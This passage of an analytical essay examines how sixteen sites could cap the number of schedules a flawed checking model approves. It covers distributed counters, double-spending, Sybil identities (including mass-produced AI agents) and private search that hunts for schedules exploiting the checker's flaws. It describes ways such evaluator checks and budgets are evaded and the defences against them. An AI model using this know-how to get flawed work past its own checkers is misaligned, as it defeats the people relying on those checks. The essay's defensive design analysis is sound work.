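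In the water example, each of the sixteen sites would start with 100 checks. Suppose a storm cuts one site's connection after it has used 30. It can still use its other 70, while the other fifteen sites use or trade their 1,500. The total can't exceed 1,600, because no check belongs to two sites at once. But if the towns that rely on the isolated site need only 10 more checks, the other sites can't use the remaining 60. At most 1,540 checks are then used in the round, even if towns elsewhere have run short.

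The isolated site had 70 checks left at its last update to the other sites. If they reclaim and share out those 70 while the site is still running, the total could reach 1,670. The counter's records allow the other sites to recover the share of a site that has failed permanently, but they cannot distinguish a failed site from a disconnected one. A simpler rule is for all shares to expire at the end of the round. A broken connection then wastes at most one round's share, provided the sites' clocks roughly agree.

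This method suits any quantity whose total is the sum of what each site uses. According to *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), the only condition is that the shares add up to no more than the amount available. Checks and approvals add up this way, but joint nats do not. If instances' choices were linked, every site could stay within its share of nats while the fleet exceeded the cap. A budget without a central counter should therefore use a unit such as checks.

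### Limiting what cheats can spend

The bounded counter can handle sites that crash, but not sites that report false counts. A site could use its 70 checks and keep reporting that it had 70 left, so parties that don't trust one another need allowances that others can verify.

The issuer digitally signs each allowance so that nobody can forge it, and the owner signs each use so that nobody else can spend it. But a company could still copy its allowance and present it to two sites, so each use needs a serial number, and somebody has to check for repeated numbers.

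*Distributed Quota Enforcement for Spam Control* (Walfish, Zamfirescu and colleagues, 2006) describes a system that gives each email sender a quota of electronic stamps. The recipient's mail system checks with an enforcer that a stamp is unused, and the enforcer then cancels it to prevent reuse. According to a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Measuring the performance of a Distributed Quota Enforcement system for spam control* (2006), a few thousand high-end PCs could have handled these checks for all the world's email at the time. A water fleet that checks 16,000 schedules a round would need far less computing power, but every site would still have to consult the same enforcer.

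Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin avoid a central enforcer by having the participants agree on one order for all payments. Computer scientists call this kind of agreement consensus. No method can guarantee consensus without randomness if messages can take arbitrarily long and even one participant may fail. *The Consensus Number of a Cryptocurrency* (Guerraoui, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019) proved that payments don't need consensus as long as each account has a single owner.

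The reason is that only the owner can spend from the account, so the owner alone decides the order of its payments and numbers them. Before accepting a payment, the other participants confirm that

- the payer owns the account,
- they have processed all the payer's earlier payments,
- the balance is large enough, and
- they have already seen any incoming money that the payment depends on.

Nobody has to decide whether company A paid before company B.

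An owner could still sign two different payments with the same number. Guerraoui and colleagues guard against this with a secure broadcast, which ensures that all honest participants accept the same messages from each sender in the same order. In one version, a payment goes through only after more than two-thirds of the participants have acknowledged it.

With sixteen sites, a payment needs 11 acknowledgments. Any two groups of 11 share at least six sites. If no more than five sites cheat, at least one of those six is honest and will not acknowledge two payments with the same number, so at most one can go through. Six cheating sites could acknowledge both payments, showing one to five of the honest sites and the other to the remaining five, so that each collects 11 acknowledgments.

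If an owner tries to spend the same funds twice, both payments may fail to get enough acknowledgments, which blocks the account. Other accounts are unaffected. In an early trial with up to 100 participants, this system handled 1.5 to 6 times as many payments as one based on consensus.

For the water fleet, each company would own an account of checks and deduct one check for every schedule it submits. This works only if the sites divide the budget among the companies beforehand. Guerraoui and colleagues also prove that when several parties can draw from the same account, they do need consensus among themselves.

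The proof shows that companies can use a shared account to reach agreement. Suppose three companies share an account that holds six checks. Company 1 tries to withdraw five, company 2 tries to withdraw four and company 3 tries to withdraw three. Any two of these amounts add up to at least seven, so only one withdrawal can succeed. The remaining balance is one, two or three, which is the number of the company whose withdrawal succeeded. The companies could use this to agree on anything, so running the account must be at least as hard as reaching agreement.

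Parties sharing a budget may need to agree on the order of spending only when the budget is nearly empty. *CryptoConcurrency* (Tonkikh and Kuznetsov, 2022) describes a system in which several owners can spend from one account at the same time, without consensus, as long as their combined spending doesn't exceed the balance. If 1,000 checks remain and three companies want 16 each, the order makes no difference, but if only 20 remain, it decides which company gets its 16.

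Protection against cheats makes the sites more dependent on their connections. An isolated site with honest partners could keep using its 70 checks during the storm. If every check needs 11 acknowledgments, companies that can reach only that site can't use any checks until the connection returns.

Signatures also don't reveal unreported checks. They prove that a company paid for 16 checks, but the site that runs the model could test thousands of schedules for a favored customer and record only 16.

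### What happens when identities are free?

The two-thirds rule assumes that everyone knows who the participants are. If the owner of one site could register 15 false ones, they would control 16 of 31 sites, more than enough to break the rule. A company could also multiply its share of the budget by opening extra accounts, as Baidu's team did at ImageNet.

Better accounting cannot enforce a cap in an open network unless something also limits who can take part. *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases* (2020) proves that a database run jointly by its users can be immune to false identities if and only if its rules survive merging. This means that if two users separately make changes that respect a rule, the combined result must respect it too. A rule that people may only add entries to a list meets this condition, but a cap on spending does not.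 If the cap is 1,600 checks and 1,590 have been run, two disconnected sites could each run ten more and record a total of 1,600, but the merged record would show 1,610.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) explains why that is difficult without a central authority. The paper assumes that participants know one another only through messages and that every message arrives. They can use cryptography, but nobody vouches for who they are. One participant can tell that two others are separate only by setting them a task that a single party couldn't do. The task might be to solve a computing puzzle, store a large amount of random data or reply within a short time.

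Such tests have serious weaknesses. They must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so a company with a thousand times as much computing power can pass a thousand times under different names. Everyone must also take the test at once, or a cheat can solve one puzzle after another under new names without limit. A storage test can last longer, because the tester can keep asking for random excerpts of the data, but it takes up most of the participant's disk.

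Letting accepted participants vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If ten participants are enough to admit a newcomer, ten cheats can admit as many false names as they like. Even one cheat with minimal resources can gain extra names if participants don't all test newcomers at the same time. Suppose there are 1,000 honest participants. The cheat can approach them in groups of ten, using a different name for each group, and end up with 100 names that ten honest participants each vouch for.

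Douceur concludes that participants could do without an authority only if

- they all had nearly equal resources,
- they tested every identity at the same time across the whole system, and
- they required more vouchers than there were faulty participants.

He considers these conditions unrealistic for any large system.

AI agents make the problem worse because copying one costs almost nothing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or about 88 agents per person. If each agent were entitled to 16 checks, the average owner would get about 1,400, even if no owner was trying to deceive anyone.

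Methods that prove a user is a unique human, such as biometric scans, don't help count AI instances. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) suggests identifying agents by features of their underlying model, statements from their operators, or deposits of money. It adds that no current standard guarantees that two agents are separate parties.

The most common remedy is an authority that gives each party one certified identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* credits Douceur with proving that only this approach could eliminate the attack completely. In practice, someone has to verify each applicant by hand or in person, which is slow and expensive, and also find and cancel lost or stolen identities. The sites would no longer be fully independent, but the authority would only need to keep a register of water companies. The sites could do all the accounting without showing it their plans.

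Douceur warns against relying on a register kept for another purpose. For example, one storage system identified computers partly by their internet addresses, and a proposed privacy change to the address system would have weakened that protection.

Another remedy is to require computing work, as Bitcoin does, or a stake of money, as other systems do, for each identity. Like a price on candidates, this favors whoever has more money, and honest newcomers have to meet the requirement too. Computing work would be a particularly poor choice here, because the companies that can search hardest already have the most computing power. Neither requirement limits the total number of checks. If each new identity brought another 16 checks, the total would grow with the number of identities, so the sites would have to fix it at 1,600 and use the requirement only to divide it.

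Giving newcomers smaller allowances has the same weakness. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that AI agents share, gives new agents very little influence until others have approved their work. Enough new agents together could still outweigh the established ones.

*AgentValve* (2026) limits payments by AI agents through links of trust instead of by counting identities. Each link has a fixed capacity, and every payment must pass through at least one link. In its tests, ordinary caps on the number or volume of payments let an attacker with m false identities spend m times the cap. With trust links, the attacker's total stayed at the original cap because all the false identities had to share the same few connections to honest agents. However, an attacker can use up honest agents' capacity. If a payment may pass through up to six links, each unit the attacker spends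 can drain five units of that capacity. A small town with no established links would also struggle to get any checks.

### Private search leaves no record

A certified register and signed allowances would let the sites count every official check. But suppose the supplier also gives each water company a copy of the checking model to use for planning when the network is down. A company could then test a million schedules on its own computers and send only the best one to an official site.

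The official record would show one check, as it would for a planner that sorts schedules in its own simulator. But a copy of the official model has exactly the same flaws, so the schedule it scores best out of a million would almost certainly be a bad one passed by mistake, and the official model would approve it too.

A company can do this without being dishonest, since any planner that uses a local copy to improve its schedules before submitting them is searching in this way. The sites could require companies to report their private checks, but could not reliably detect unreported ones.

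Email stamps and payment systems only need to count completed transactions. Writing a thousand drafts of an email does not make the final message more harmful, but when a flawed model checks schedules, every rejected draft makes the winning schedule more suspect. An optimization budget therefore has to limit rejected drafts too, which systems built to count transactions don't do.

A schedule has no physical effect until a controller opens or closes valves. If controllers accept only schedules with a fresh approval from at least 11 of the 16 sites, nobody can use a schedule without leaving a record, however they found it. A company that can reprogram its own pumps can skip this check, so the sites would need tamper-resistant equipment or a regulator that inspects the equipment.

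Once companies have private copies, a budget for approvals can therefore still be enforced, but a budget for search can't. This is a serious loss, because the official site's operators can't tell how far a schedule's risk exceeds the base rate without knowing whether it is the best of 16 or of a million. They can limit how many schedules the towns carry out, but not how likely each one is to be faulty, so even with one approval per town, a thousand towns could carry out a thousand faulty schedules.

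Approvals are more useful for limiting how many towns try something new at once. Suppose the 100 towns share repair crews that can deal with two burst mains a day. The sites could approve at most two new schedules a day, while the other towns kept schedules that had already run safely. New schedules could then cause at most two bursts on their first day, no matter how hard anyone had searched. The sites could also wait for one town's results before approving a similar schedule for another, which would slow copying.

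Under this rule, however, each town could try a new schedule only about once every 50 days. Such a small budget is also hard to split among sixteen sites, since fourteen would start with no approvals and have to request one from elsewhere. The rule also would not catch a flaw that matters only in a hard frost. At two a day, many towns could adopt faulty schedules over a mild autumn, and their mains could burst on the same winter morning.

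### Keeping the model secret or varying it

The sites could make search countable again by keeping the checking model private. Companies would then need an official check for every schedule they wanted to test, so the budget of 1,600 would again limit the search. But towns could no longer use the model offline, and outside engineers would need special access to examine it for flaws.

Secrecy is also easier to break than the accounts. A company can use an allowance twice only if six of the sixteen sites are dishonest, but a single site can leak the model, and a leak can't be undone. Even without a leak, companies could learn something about the model by training an imitation on the schedules that the sites had approved and rejected. If their own simulators also leave out the pressure surge, they might not even need the imitation. Secrecy would still slow down a company that had to discover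 the model's errors through checks that count against its allowance, so it may be worth having while it lasts.

Varying the model would make a private copy less useful. Suppose the sites have ten models, each with a different flaw, and pick one at random for every check. A company with a copy of one model could find a schedule that exploits its flaw, but the schedule would pass only one check in ten. But if the company could keep resubmitting it, 16 attempts would give it an 81 percent chance of passing at least once. The sites would have to count rejected schedules against the budget as well as approved ones, or refuse to check the same schedule twice.

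A stricter rule would require all ten models to approve. That would stop any schedule that relied on a flaw in only one of them, but it would also reject more sound schedules. If each model independently rejected 5 percent of sound schedules, the rule would reject about 40 percent of them. The extra models protect only against errors they don't share, and the language models Iyengar tested as judges often accepted the same wrong answers.

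The sites could also replace the model regularly, so that some of what companies had learned about the old version would no longer be useful. But for every new version, the engineers would have to repeat the roughly 300,000 real-world tests needed to show that its error rate is low enough. Replacing the model every month would reduce both the time companies have to find its errors and the time engineers have to measure its error rate.
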